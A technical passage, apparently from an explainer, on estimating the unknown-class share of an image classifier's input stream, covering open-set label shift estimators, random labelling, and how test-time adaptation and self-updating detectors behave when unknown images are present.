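Engineers measure the false rejection rate FR and the false acceptance rate FA on test images before deployment. With the 5% and 50% used earlier, a rejection rate of 7.25% gives an estimate of 2.25/45, or 5%. The formula is right only while both error rates stay the same:

| What has changed since the test | True share | Rejection rate | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|
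| Nothing | 5% | 7.25% | 5% |
| Nearer unknowns raise false acceptance to 80% | 25% | 8.75% | 8% |
| Blur doubles false rejection to 10% | 1% | 10.4% | 12% |
| Sharper photographs cut false rejection to 3% | 1% | 3.5% | −3% |

An error in the false acceptance rate scales the estimate. In the second row, the system rejects so few of the unknown images that the estimate is a third of the true share. Each extra percentage point of false rejections adds about 2.2 percentage points to the estimate, even if hardly any images are unknown. This second error is more serious where π is around 1%, because a slightly dirty lens could cause enough false rejections to triple the estimate.

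### Why more uploads don't help

With 10,000 uploads and a true share of 1%, random variation alone moves the estimate by about one point either way. More uploads would reduce that variation, but they wouldn't reveal the current error rates. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data*, give a short argument that the problem remains even for someone who knows exactly what known-class images look like. Take any share π* larger than the true π. The same stream then has two descriptions:

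(1 − π)·P_known + π·P_unknown = (1 − π*)·P_known + π*·P*

where P* = [(π* − π)·P_known + π·P_unknown] / π*.

Suppose 950 of 1,000 uploads look like ordinary products and 50 are dogs. The unknown share could be 5%, or it could be 10% if 50 of the apparent products are unknown objects that look just like shoes, dresses and bags. It can't be lower than 5%, because no mixture of ordinary products accounts for the dogs. Anyone who reports 5% as the unknown share is assuming that no unknown images look like known ones, and that the known ones still look as they did in training.

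### Open-set label shift

Garg and colleagues worked out which assumptions are enough in open-set label shift, the setting from the first section in which the shares can change but each known class keeps its appearance. A fixed appearance alone isn't sufficient. It is also necessary, outside some special cases, that there is a group of images that unknown images never resemble, and that this group is varied enough to work out the balance among known classes. Garg and colleagues constructed an example in which this condition holds and the answer is still ambiguous. Here it is for a site with two classes and five kinds of photograph:

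| Kind of photograph | Of shoes | Of bags | Of the stream | Unknown, first answer | Unknown, second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 56% | 35.6% | 6.8% | 0% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 20.7% | 2.7% | 0% |
| C | 20% | 10% | 9.0% | 0% | 0.2% |
| D | 10% | 4% | 4.2% | 0% | 0.3% |
| E | 0% | 0% | 30.5% | 30.5% | 30.5% |
| **Total** | 100% | 100% | 100% | **40%** | **31%** |

The first answer has 30% shoes and 30% bags, and the second has 19% shoes and 50% bags. Both reproduce the stream exactly. Kind A makes up 35.6% of the stream. In the first answer, shoes and bags account for 0.30 × 40% + 0.30 × 56% = 28.8%, which leaves 6.8% for unknown images. In the second, they account for 0.19 × 40% + 0.50 × 56% = 35.6%, which leaves none. An operator who knew that unknown images never look like kinds C and D could settle on an unknown share of 40%, but the data don't contain that fact.

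Either of two stronger conditions removes the ambiguity. Under "strong positivity", every known class has some photographs that nothing else resembles. If a tenth of shoe photographs show the sole, nothing else looks like a sole, and soles make up 3% of the stream, then shoes make up 30% of it. Repeating this calculation for each known class and subtracting the total from 100% gives the unknown share. Under "separability", no unknown image looks like any known-class image, and the known classes differ enough that none is a blend of the others.

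### Learning from positive and unlabelled examples

The calculation with the soles is an example of mixture proportion estimation, finding how much of an unlabelled collection comes from a group with labelled examples. This problem is part of a field called learning from positive and unlabelled examples. Here the shoes are the positive examples and the stream is the unlabelled collection.

A site with k classes could solve k such problems and subtract the results from 100%. But the usual methods tend to overestimate each class a little, and these errors add up. If a site has 20 classes and overestimates each by one percentage point, its estimate of the unknown share is 20 points too low.

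PULSE, the method that Garg and colleagues propose, uses the separate estimates only for the relative balance among known classes:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Estimate how common each known class is in the stream, and rescale the results to add up to 100%.
3. Resample the labelled images to match that balance.
4. Train a second network to tell the resampled images from the stream, and use its scores to estimate the unknown share.
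5. Drop the stream images that look most like known ones, in proportion to the estimated known share, and retrain on the rest. Repeat the estimate and the retraining until they settle.
6. Combine the two networks into a classifier with one extra label, "unknown".

Without the fifth step, a large network could memorise which shoes came from the stream and learn to call them unknown.

The estimates in steps 2 and 4 come from a technique called best bin estimation. The software picks a high cut-off on the network's score for "known" and compares how often images exceed it:

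known share ≈ (fraction of stream images above the cut-off) / (fraction of labelled images above it)

If 40% of labelled images and 38% of the stream exceed the cut-off, the estimated known share is 38/40, or 95%, and π̂ is 5%. This is the rejection-rate correction with a threshold strict enough that the false acceptance rate should be zero. The estimate doesn't depend on how unknown images score, as long as none exceed the cut-off. The software chooses the cut-off that gives the smallest ratio, with a penalty for cut-offs that too few images exceed.

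If a tenth of the unknown images exceed the cut-off, the estimate falls from 5% to 3.8%. This can happen, since the surgery classifier in the second section was more confident about some unknown frames than about known ones. Blur causes a larger error. If it reduces the fraction of known images above the cut-off from 40% to 36%, the estimate rises from 5% to 14.5%.

Garg and colleagues tested PULSE on seven datasets, five of them image datasets. They held some classes back as unknown and changed the proportions of the others. Accuracy in the table counts "unknown" as the correct label for an unknown image. The last two columns give the error in the estimated unknown share, in percentage points.

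| Known classes from | Accuracy, original classifier | Accuracy, PULSE | Share error, separate problems | Share error, PULSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 67.1% | 86.1% | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 46.6% | 63.4% | 29.8 | 7.8 |
| Entity30 (everyday objects and animals) | 32.0% | 58.0% | 39.4 | 5.4 |
| BreakHis (tumour slides) | 70.0% | 79.1% | 5.9 | 5.4 |
| DermNet (skin diseases) | 41.4% | 48.9% | 31.3 | 4.3 |

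PULSE clearly beats solving the problems separately. But on CIFAR-100, a simpler method estimated the unknown share more accurately, with an error of 4.6 points. That method trains one network to distinguish labelled images from those in the stream.

In these tests, between 22% and 64% of the images were unknown. An error of five percentage points is tolerable at those levels, but it would hide a rise from 1% to 5% on a shopping site. The known images in the stream came from the same collections as the training images, so the tests satisfied the assumption about appearance by design.

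### Newer estimators

Ye, Tsuchida and colleagues (2025), in *Open Set Label Shift with Test Time Out-of-Distribution Reference*, estimate the unknown share and the balance among known classes without retraining, using the outputs of an existing classifier and an existing detector of unknown images. The estimates can also correct the classifier for the new balance. This method suits a site that can't train a new network every week, but it depends on assumptions about how the detector behaves on the stream.

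Liu and colleagues allow unknown images to overlap with known ones. They assume instead that the distribution of each class, including the unknown one, equals that of a reference class multiplied by exp(α_k + β_k·φ(x)), where φ(x) are features chosen in advance. Under mild further conditions, this assumption determines all the shares and allows a confidence interval for each. They believe no earlier method for this setting could provide such intervals.

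In simulations that satisfied the assumption, the method's 95% intervals contained the true unknown share 94% to 95% of the time. Its typical error was 4 points, compared with about 10 for PULSE. On a table of phone specifications, where the most expensive of four price ranges was the unknown class and made up 40% of the data, the method estimated 41.4%, with an interval from 38.7% to 44.2%. PULSE's estimate of 38.8% was about as close, but its estimates of the shares of the three cheaper price ranges were far off.

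Liu and colleagues didn't test photographs, but suggest using a trained network's features as φ. Expensive phones are a coherent class, whereas a shopping site's unknown images might include dogs, belts and screenshots. One exponential factor seems unlikely to describe such a mixture well, and if it doesn't, the intervals may be too narrow.

Both of these methods require the known classes to keep the same appearance. Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025), in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, proved that strong positivity is no longer enough when that appearance changes. For any method, there is a case where strong positivity holds and a perfect rule exists, but the method's expected error is at least 50%.

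The CoLOR method relies on two assumptions. Some available rule must separate known from unknown images perfectly, and every known image in the stream must be of a kind that could have appeared in training, even if it was rare there. CoLOR trains several detectors together, each required to flag a different fraction of the stream while flagging as few training images as possible. It then keeps the detector that flags the most of the stream without flagging more than 1% of held-out training images. The fraction of the stream this detector flags also serves as an estimate of the unknown share.

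Chaudhari and colleagues tested this on photographs of places, with indoor scenes as the known classes and a type of outdoor scene as the unknown one. About 7% of the stream was unknown. They changed the known classes by varying the mix of subtypes within each, and measured the AUROC for detecting the unknown scenes:

| Method | Known classes unchanged | Known classes changed |
|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 82% | 73% |
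| One network that separates training images from the stream | 100% | 91% |
| CoLOR | 100% | 98% |

They also found that the existing methods got much worse as the unknown share fell, while CoLOR held up better. These figures measure how well the methods detect unknown images, not the error in the estimated share. CoLOR could handle more boots in winter if the training set contained some boots. A new camera that makes every shoe blurrier than any training photograph would break its second assumption, and CoLOR could then count the blurrier shoes as unknown.

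### Two streams with the same scores

Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proves what this ambiguity costs a system that sets its own threshold without labels. (The paper's other main result, on detectors that corrupt themselves by learning from the stream, belongs to the next section.) Suppose the original threshold rejects α = 10% of known-class images, and consider two streams of 1,000 uploads:

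- **Harmless drift:** Every upload belongs to a known class, but some photographs have become harder to recognise. Now 145 of the 1,000 score above the threshold.
- **Contamination:** The known classes look as they always did, so 95 of 950 score above the threshold. The other 50 uploads are unknown, and their scores are distributed exactly like those of the known images above the threshold. That again makes 145.

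The two streams have the same distribution of scores, so software without labels must treat them alike. To keep the false rejection rate at 10% under harmless drift, it can reject at most 100 of the 145. Under contamination, the unknown images are spread evenly among those 145, so rejecting 100 of them catches 100/145, or 69%, of the unknown images. In general, the limit is

κ = α / (π + α(1 − π))

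When α is 10%, κ is 92% at an unknown share of 1%, 69% at 5% and 53% at 10%. A reviewer would find out which stream it was by labelling some of the images. Under contamination, the site could then return to the original threshold and catch all 50 unknown images with a false rejection rate of 10%.

The proof uses unknown images that are as hard as possible to tell from known ones. Dogs that score far above every shoe are easier to catch, so κ isn't a prediction for ordinary photographs. But a guarantee that has to hold under any drift limits how many unknown images the software can catch, even when they are easy to spot. The whole stream might consist of known images that have changed, so the software can never reject more than 10% of it. At an unknown share of 25%, it would therefore catch at most 40% of the unknown images.

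### Setting a safe threshold without knowing the share

Balachandran's calibration method, CDC (certified decontaminated calibration), accepts this limit. It uses an upper limit on the unknown share to keep the false rejection rate below α:

1. For each of the last n uploads, find the fraction of stored training images with a score at least as high. This fraction is called a p-value, and it is small for an image that looks unusual.
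2. Estimate the unknown share as 1 − (number of p-values above 0.5)/(n/2), then add a margin for chance to get an upper limit π_up.
3. Set the threshold so that the system rejects a fraction α(1 − π_up) of recent uploads, less a second margin for chance.

If no upload is unknown and nothing has drifted, about half of the p-values should exceed 0.5. If only 1,900 of 4,000 do, the estimated unknown share is 1 − 1,900/2,000, or 5%. With margins set for 95% confidence, π_up is 9.3% and the system rejects the highest-scoring 6.9% of images.

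The third step is safe because it assumes the worst case, that every rejected image belongs to a known class. If 10 of every 100 uploads are unknown and the system rejects 9, it falsely rejects at most 9 of the 90 known images, or 10%.

Drift makes known images score higher, which reduces the number of p-values above 0.5 and raises the estimate. If blur alone reduced the share of uploads with p-values above 0.5 from 50% to 45%, CDC would estimate an unknown share of 10% on a stream with no unknown images. This protects ordinary sellers from false rejections, but the estimate can't be used to measure π.

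The estimate can also be too low if many unknown images look more typical than half of the training images and there is little drift to compensate. Unlabelled data cannot rule this out. Balachandran therefore also offers a version where the operator sets π_up by policy, for example at 20%. The guarantee then holds for any unknown share up to that figure, whatever the unknown images look like.

Balachandran tested CDC on 96 combinations of network and dataset, covering photographs, text and documents. The target false rejection rate was 10%, but thresholds set on the training data produced about 19%. In 1,695 tests with noticeable drift and an unknown share of at most 10%, CDC's false rejection rate averaged 4.2% and never exceeded 7.5%.

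This safety reduced detection. In the median test, CDC caught 67% as many unknown images as a threshold set with labels. The median was 81% at an unknown share of 1%, 75% at 5% and 54% at 10%. The last two figures are slightly above κ, which is possible because real unknown images are less confusing than those in the proof. The false rejection rate averaged 4.2%, although 10% was allowed, which suggests that some of the lost detections came from the margins rather than the theoretical limit.

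### Labelling a random sample

The practical way to measure π is to choose uploads at random, have people label them, and count the unknown ones. This works even if the classifier is poor or the photographs have changed. If a fraction p of n labelled uploads is unknown, an approximate 95% confidence interval, known as the Wilson interval, is

[ p + z²/(2n) ± z·√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

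When 5% of the sample is unknown and labelling takes 20 seconds per image:

| Labelled uploads | Unknown among them | 95% interval for π | Labelling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 2.7% to 9.0% | 1.1 hours |
| 1,000 | 50 | 3.8% to 6.5% | 5.6 hours |

A labelled sample of 200 is enough to tell an unknown share of 5% from one of 25%, but not from one of 8%. In the earlier best-bin example, 10,000 unlabelled uploads would leave an uncertainty of about 2.4 points either way, even if every assumption held. Labelling 1,000 uploads would leave about 1.4 points.

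Measuring a small unknown share requires a larger sample. If 1% of uploads are unknown, a sample of 200 has a 13% chance of containing none of them. Finding none in 200 shows with 95% confidence only that the share is below about 1.5%.

Engineers could instead use the labels to update the error rates in the rejection-rate correction, but this is less efficient than counting the unknown images directly. A sample of 1,000 images with 50 unknown ones gives an estimate of the false acceptance rate that is accurate only to within about 14 percentage points either way.

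The sample should cover the whole period of interest, because uploads from one afternoon may not be typical. Reviewers' mistakes can also distort the estimate. If they call 2% of ordinary products unknown, a true share of 1% will look like 3%. A second review of the images marked as unknown would catch many of these mistakes with little extra work, because there are few such images.

The sample must include accepted images, not only the rejected ones that reviewers already label. With a true share of 5% and the usual error rates, 34% of rejected images are unknown, about seven times the share in the stream. Multiplying 34% by the rejection rate of 7.25% gives 2.5%, half the true share, because the system accepted the other half of the unknown images. If nearer unknowns then raised the false acceptance rate to 90%, this estimate would fall to 0.5%, and the operator might think the problem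 had gone away.

Reviewers' existing labels are still useful if the site also samples accepted images and weights the two groups correctly:

π̂ = R·(unknown fraction among rejected images) + (1 − R)·(unknown fraction among accepted images)

If reviewers already label every rejected image, labelling another 200 accepted uploads at random gives an estimate of the unknown share with an uncertainty of about 2.1 percentage points either way. Without the reviewers' labels, labelling 200 uploads drawn at random from the whole stream gives an uncertainty of about 3 points.

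## What happens when the classifier adapts itself to the incoming images?

Labelling takes time, and in the meantime the photographs may look different from the training images. Test-time adaptation tries to correct for this difference by changing the network slightly with each unlabelled batch, so the unknown share π can now affect the error rates M_known and M_unknown themselves.

### Recomputing the statistics of a batch

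Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers. Such a layer takes one feature at a time and rescales its value x in two steps:

x̄ = (x − μ)/σ and x′ = γ·x̄ + β

Here μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are a scale and a shift the network learned in training. A frozen network uses the μ and σ of its training images. If dim light lowers the feature's value in every photograph, the training μ and σ no longer match the incoming images.

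The simplest form of adaptation re-estimates μ and σ from the incoming batch. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) proposes this as a baseline and combines the new estimates with the training statistics, which act as a prior.

Unknown images in the batch distort the estimates. If a fraction π of the batch is unknown, then

mean = (1 − π)·μ_known + π·μ_unknown

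variance = (1 − π)·σ²_known + π·σ²_unknown + π(1 − π)·(μ_known − μ_unknown)²

Suppose a feature had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in training, and one shoe scored 12, or +1 after normalisation. In dim light the known classes have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, and the same shoe scores 7. The unknown images have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Statistics used | Mean | Standard deviation | The dim shoe after normalisation |
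|---|---|---|---|
| From training | 10 | 2 | −1.5 |
| From the batch, π = 0 | 6 | 1 | +1.0 |
| From the batch, π = 1% | 6.04 | 1.08 | +0.9 |
| From the batch, π = 25% | 7 | 2 | 0.0 |
| From the batch, π = 50% | 8 | 2.24 | −0.4 |
| From the batch, π = 75% | 9 | 2 | −1.0 |

Without unknown images, the new statistics restore the shoe's original value exactly. At π = 75%, most of the correction is lost. The photograph is the same in every row, so the value the network computes for a shoe now depends on what other people upload at the same time.

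The formula also suggests that unknown images do more damage when their features are further from those of the known classes, although these distant images are easier to reject. The damage from this step lasts only for the current batch, because each batch has its own statistics.

Correct statistics don't guarantee correct labels either. Bian, Luo and colleagues prove this in *Beyond Domain Alignment* (2026) with four classes whose features point right, left, up and down. If a corruption reverses every direction, the overall mean, the spread and the similarities between images stay the same, but every image gets the label of the opposite class. To address this, they train a small correction network on labelled pairs of clean and corrupted images before deployment, then freeze it. They tested it only with equal numbers of known and unknown images.

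### Learning to be confident

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, added a learning step. Tent recomputes the batch statistics and then adjusts γ and β to reduce the entropy of the predictions:

H = −Σ_k p_k·log p_k

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. Confident predictions on corrupted images are right more often than less confident ones, so in effect Tent uses the confident predictions to guide the others. For a single image, entropy can be minimized trivially by giving the top class a probability of 100%. Tent avoids this by using the same γ and β for the whole batch. γ and β make up less than 1% of the network's parameters, and each update takes effect from the next batch.

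On ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, recomputed statistics alone gave an error of 49.9%, and Tent reduced it to 44.0%. The best robust training without extra stylised images had reached an error of 50.2%. Every test image belonged to a known class, but Tent could still fail when the original classifier was mostly wrong. It raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8% on a network trained on handwritten digits and tested on house numbers.

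Now suppose the batch contains the first dog from the first section, with probabilities of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2% for shoe, dress and bag. The gradient of the entropy with respect to each logit is

∂H/∂z_k = −p_k·(log p_k + H)

which comes to −0.30 for shoe, +0.19 for dress and +0.11 for bag. To reduce the entropy, an update raises the shoe logit and lowers the other two. If we apply two steps of size 1 directly to the logits, the probability of "shoe" rises to 89.6% and then 92.8%. The dog's unknown score falls from 0.156 to 0.072, so the system that rejected it at a threshold of 0.10 now accepts it. A real shoe with the same three probabilities would give exactly the same gradient, so the entropy contains nothing that could tell the two apart. And because Tent changes γ and β instead of the dog's own logits, the update affects other images too.

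In *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) traced the extra confidence mostly to longer feature vectors. The weights of the last layer stay fixed, so lengthening these vectors is the network's main way to get larger logits. In their experiment, the vectors of both known and unknown images grew steadily during adaptation but stayed stable in length without it. This is bad for scores such as energy, which rely on unknown images having smaller logits.

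Hu, Bian and colleagues (2026) report results that let us separate the two steps in *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*. The known images were corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, and the unknown images, which made up half of every batch, were corrupted pictures of house numbers.

| Method | Accuracy on known images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen network | 81.7% | 77.9% |
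| Recomputed statistics only | 84.2% | 80.4% |
| Tent | 79.1% | 67.8% |

Recomputing the statistics helped even when half the images in the batch were unknown. The learning step more than cancelled that gain and made the unknown images much harder to detect.

Part of the harm builds up over time. Li and Shelhamer ran a similar test in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, but restored the original network before each new kind of corruption. With these resets, Tent reached 85.3% on known images. The network is almost certainly the one Hu and colleagues used, since the frozen network's results agree to within about 0.01 points, but Li and Shelhamer's batches were twice as large. Detection was still poor with the resets, and Tent's AUROC was 70.0%.

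### Keeping unknown images out of the updates

Four methods try to control what the network learns from:

- **SAR**, from *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023), skips images whose entropy exceeds a fixed limit. For the rest, it minimises the highest entropy that any small change to the parameters could produce. This has the same form as adversarial training, with the change applied to parameters instead of pixels. SAR also restores the original parameters if the average entropy falls suspiciously low, a sign that the network is giving everything the same confident answer. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) extends SAR with a stored set of class prototypes (typical feature vectors) to stop the features from collapsing.
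- **OSTTA**, from *Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (Lee, Das and colleagues, 2023), compares the adapted network with the original one. It learns only from images whose predicted label has gained confidence. The reasoning is that correctly labelled images dominate the updates and pull each other up, while images with wrong labels tend to be left behind.
- **SoTTA** keeps a memory of images with a high top probability and learns only from those.
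- **UniEnt** measures how similar each image is to the class prototypes and fits two bell curves to the results, one for known and one for unknown images. It then minimises the entropy of the images it judges known and maximises the entropy of the others.

UniEnt's second step resembles outlier exposure, except that the software has to guess which images are outliers. Li and Shelhamer measured how good these guesses are, using corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs and an equal number of house numbers:

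| Method | Unknown images treated as known | Known images kept and correctly labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Tent (no filter) | 100% | 85% |
| SAR | 91% | 82% |
| OSTTA | 47% | 52% |
| SoTTA | 32% | 61% |
| UniEnt | 23% | 69% |

SAR's filter barely works here because the network makes confident predictions on so many house numbers. OSTTA discards a large share of the useful images, but this only slows its learning. UniEnt's mistakes on known images are more harmful because it trains the network to be unsure about those images.

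Sorting known from unknown images gets harder with more classes. Zhao and colleagues found that sorting with two bell curves like UniEnt's was correct for 75% of images on corrupted CIFAR-10 but only 55% on ImageNet-C. Even with the best entropy threshold, chosen with hindsight, only 67% of ImageNet-C images were sorted correctly. Their method, ROSETTA, therefore avoids maximising entropy. It turns the features of supposedly known images towards the class prototypes without lengthening them, and shortens the features of supposedly unknown images.

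A two-group filter may also struggle when unknown images are rare. At π = 1%, about half of the batches of 64 contain no unknown image, but the filter still fits two groups. On a stream of corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs with no unknown images, Li and Shelhamer measured 83.8% accuracy for UniEnt and 87.9% for Tent. UniEnt's accuracy was higher, at 85.6%, when half of the images were near unknowns from CIFAR-100.

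Recent methods detect far unknowns much better. With house numbers as the unknown images, Hu and colleagues report an AUROC of 92% for UniEnt and 96% for their own method, UAPA, which combines similarity to prototypes with a measure of uncertainty. Most of the advantage disappeared when they took the known and unknown classes from the same collections, with four known classes for every unknown one. The AUROC was then 62% for UniEnt, 64% for UAPA and 62% for only recomputing the batch statistics.

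A classifier can detect unknown images well and still lose a lot of accuracy on known ones. In the house-number test, Li and Shelhamer chose the entropy threshold that gave the best average of known-class accuracy and unknown rejection. At that threshold, UniEnt rejected 90% of the unknown images but correctly labeled only 65% of the known ones, compared with 85% when it accepted every image.

### Raising the unknown share in every batch

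Li and Shelhamer compared different unknown shares on ImageNet-C at its most severe level. They ran the network through all 15 corruptions without resetting it. The unknown images came from ImageNet-O, a set of related objects outside the 1,000 classes, with the same corruptions applied. Each batch of 64 images was 25%, 50% or 75% unknown. The network is a ResNet-50 with batch normalisation in all but the last two rows.

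| Method | Known accuracy, π = 25% | π = 50% | π = 75% | AUROC, π = 25% | π = 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| Tent | 7.2% | 5.6% | 4.0% | 45.2% | 39.2% |
| SoTTA | 4.8% | 3.9% | 2.7% | 47.0% | 42.2% |
| UniEnt | 36.7% | 35.5% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 53.6% |
| OSTTA | 40.1% | 38.3% | 35.0% | 43.8% | 41.9% |
| SAR | 29.6% | 26.3% | 18.4% | 41.4% | 43.8% |
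| SAR, ResNet-50 with group normalisation | 35.3% | 30.2% | 28.7% | 51.3% | 52.9% |
| SAR, vision transformer with layer normalisation | 54.4% | 53.7% | 55.6% | 69.3% | 71.0% |

The frozen network's accuracy doesn't depend on π, as expected. Every adapting network with batch normalisation got worse on known images as π rose, so the stronger reading of Jafarzadeh and colleagues' remark about robustness is true for these networks.

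The size of the effect varies. OSTTA lost five points but was still almost twice as accurate as the frozen network at π = 75%, while SAR lost its entire advantage over that network. (SAR's drop may be less steep than it appears, because another table in the same paper lists its accuracy with ImageNet-O images in half of each batch as 31.0%, not 26.3%.) Tent and SoTTA did far worse than the frozen network, but unknown images were not the main cause. Even with no unknown images in the stream, Tent reached only 9.6% and SoTTA 6.8%, so a long run of severe corruptions was enough to make them fail.

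Even for OSTTA, most of the fall in accuracy over the whole stream comes from the larger share of unknown images. If every image gets a label, OSTTA is right on 0.75 × 40.1%, or 30.1%, of all images at π = 25% and on 0.25 × 35.0%, or 8.8%, at π = 75%. If its accuracy on known images had stayed at 40.1%, the second figure would be 10.0%. The larger share of unknown images therefore accounts for about 20 of the 21 points lost, and lower accuracy on known images accounts for about one. For SAR, the same calculation gives about 15 points and 3 points, respectively.

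The comparison also favours adaptation because the frozen network does so badly on these images. On a shopping site with mostly clear photographs, adaptation would help less, and a loss of a few points could outweigh the gain.

Of the nine adapting versions of ResNet-50 that Li and Shelhamer tested, six had a higher AUROC when 75% of the images were unknown than when 25% were. Six also had a lower false acceptance rate at the threshold that accepts 95% of known images. For SAR with batch normalisation, that rate fell from 97.3% to 87.2%. These results don't support their statement that all the detection measures "consistently degrade" as the unknown share rises. A combined score for labelling and detection fell in all nine cases, largely because accuracy fell.

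These gains have little practical value. The ResNet-50 versions all have AUROCs between 39% and 54%, near or below chance, so none can usefully separate the two groups. UniEnt's improvement may still be real, since its second step has more unknown images to learn from when π is higher.

Group and layer normalisation compute the mean and standard deviation within a single image, so other uploads can't distort them. The vision transformer with layer normalisation was the steadiest network, but it also has a different design and was much more accurate before adaptation. SAR with group normalisation still lost 6.6 points. Changing the normalisation layer stops unknown images from distorting the statistics used for other images, but they can still affect the shared parameters that SAR updates.

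Adaptation was also steadier when Li and Shelhamer replaced the softmax output with a sigmoid. A sigmoid gives each class its own probability between 0 and 1, so all of them can be low at once. The network can then reduce its entropy on an image of a dog, which belongs to none of the known classes, by moving every class's probability toward 0. SAR with a sigmoid lost only 1.3 points of accuracy between π = 25% and π = 75%, but its accuracy at π = 25% was 26.2%, 3.4 points below ordinary SAR.

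### Unknown images in batches of their own

Unknown images often arrive in bursts. Li and Shelhamer tested this by sending one, two or three batches of only unknown images after each batch of known ones. They conclude that networks with batch normalisation are much more sensitive to mixed batches than to separate ones. But their separate batches correspond to unknown shares of 50%, 67% and 75%, so they cover a narrower range than the mixed ones. At equal shares, the difference mostly disappears for the two best methods:

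| Method | π = 50%, mixed | π = 50%, separate | π = 75%, mixed | π = 75%, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSTTA | 38.3% | 37.8% | 35.0% | 35.1% |
| UniEnt | 35.5% | 35.7% | 32.4% | 32.5% |
| SAR, batch normalisation | 26.3% | 13.9% | 18.4% | 19.2% |

In the separate case, each known batch is normalised with its own statistics, free of unknown images. OSTTA and UniEnt still did no better, which suggests that what they learned from unknown images caused much of the loss. SAR's results with batch normalisation were erratic, and were worst when single unknown batches came between the known ones. With group normalisation, SAR stayed at 31.4% throughout, the same as with no unknown images.

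Li and Shelhamer also tracked the loss in one of these tests. It fell by an average of 0.018 for unknown images and 0.004 for known ones, so the network seems to have become more confident on images it could not classify correctly. Individual changes varied far more, with standard deviations of 0.17 and 0.26.

### Detectors that learn what to reject

Another kind of adaptation leaves the classifier alone and updates only the unknown score. TINS, the method by Yang and colleagues that learns new negative labels from the stream, works this way. It starts with a fixed list of 2,000 negative labels. When the known labels receive less than 30% of an image's total score, the software creates an artificial word whose text features t resemble the image's features v. It does this by minimising

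1 − cos(t, v) + λ·(1/C)·Σ_c (1 + cos(t, μ_c))

where μ_c is the average image feature of known class c, and C is the number of known classes. The second term keeps the new word away from shoes, dresses and bags, in case the image was only an odd-looking shoe. TINS stores up to 2,000 such words and compares later images with them.

Yang and colleagues tested TINS with ImageNet as the known classes and photographs of scenes as the unknown images. The false acceptance rates are for a threshold that rejects 5% of known images.

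| Known to unknown images | Unknown share | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 50 | 98% | 2.25% |
| 1 to 10 | 91% | 2.18% |
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 2.47% |
| 5 to 1 | 17% | 2.65% |
| 10 to 1 | 9% | 3.48% |
| 50 to 1 | 2% | 12.22% |

TINS shows the opposite pattern from the adapting classifiers. It does well when unknown images are common and gets clearly worse only when they make up less than about a tenth of the stream. The figure for InterNeg, an earlier method that learns in a similar way, rose from 3.80% to 15.66% between the same two extremes.

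The low precision of rejection when few images are unknown may explain this. A memory built from rejected images would then consist mostly of known images, and the system would start to reject images that look like them, such as shoes.

However, the test changed the length of the stream as well as the share of unknown images. The number of known images grew from 200 to 500,000, which made the stream about fifty times as long. The number of unknown images stayed at 10,000, so TINS had as many of them to learn from in the last row as in the first. The result could reflect the low share, the large number of odd-looking known images, or both. In the first row, the threshold also depends on the ten highest-scoring known images out of 200, so the small differences among the upper rows mean little.

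Even at its worst, TINS accepted fewer of these scenes than its fixed starting point, NegLabel, which never updates its labels and accepted 20.5% in the standard test. TINS also did no worse when known and unknown images arrived in separate blocks. Averaged over four sets of unknown images, it accepted 6.7% of the unknown images in random order, 3.6% when all known images came first and 5.6% when all unknown images came first.

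Performance fell more when the kind of unknown image changed. TINS accepted 23% of close-ups of textures when they arrived after three other sets, compared with 10% when they were the only unknown images. The words it had learned from wildlife and scenes presumably helped little with textures.

### A memory that fills with known images

Detectors without TINS's safeguards can fail completely. Balachandran studied detectors that store images they judged unknown and give a higher unknown score to anything similar. After each batch, they store a fixed fraction of its images, choosing those that look most unknown. If a batch contains no unknown images, they store only known ones. Similar known images then get higher unknown scores, which makes the detectors more likely to store those too. Balachandran calls this self-poisoning.

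Let ρ_t be the fraction of known images in the memory after batch t. If the detector adds a_t images and the memory then holds n_t, simple counting gives

ρ_t = ρ_{t−1} + (a_t/n_t)·[ q(ρ_{t−1}) − ρ_{t−1} + noise ]

where q(ρ) is the expected fraction of known images among new additions when the memory already contains a fraction ρ. Contamination grows while q(ρ) is above ρ and shrinks while it is below. In the measurements, q was very close to a straight line, q(ρ) = a + b·ρ. The slope b measures the feedback, and the constant a is the fraction of wrong additions to a clean memory.

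If b is below one, the contamination settles at a/(1 − b), or at 100% if that is lower. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.5, it settles at 10%. If b is one or more, the memory eventually fills with known images, however small a is. The threshold in Balachandran's theory is therefore b = 1, and b works like the reproduction number of an epidemic.

None of the 96 combinations of network and dataset crossed it. Their slopes lay between 0.93 and 0.96, just below one. But each slope combines streams with different shares of unknown images, and separating the streams by share changes the results. The last column below shows the formula's results for Balachandran's estimates.

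| Unknown share | a | b | Contamination settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.42 | 88% |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.77 | 74% |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.90 | 20% |

At π = 1% there is hardly any feedback. The memory fills with known images because the detector has to add something after every batch, and most batches contain only known images. Feedback is important at higher shares, where it turns a small rate of mistakes into a larger one. The name "self-poisoning" therefore fits the middle of the table better than the top, even though contamination is worst at the top.

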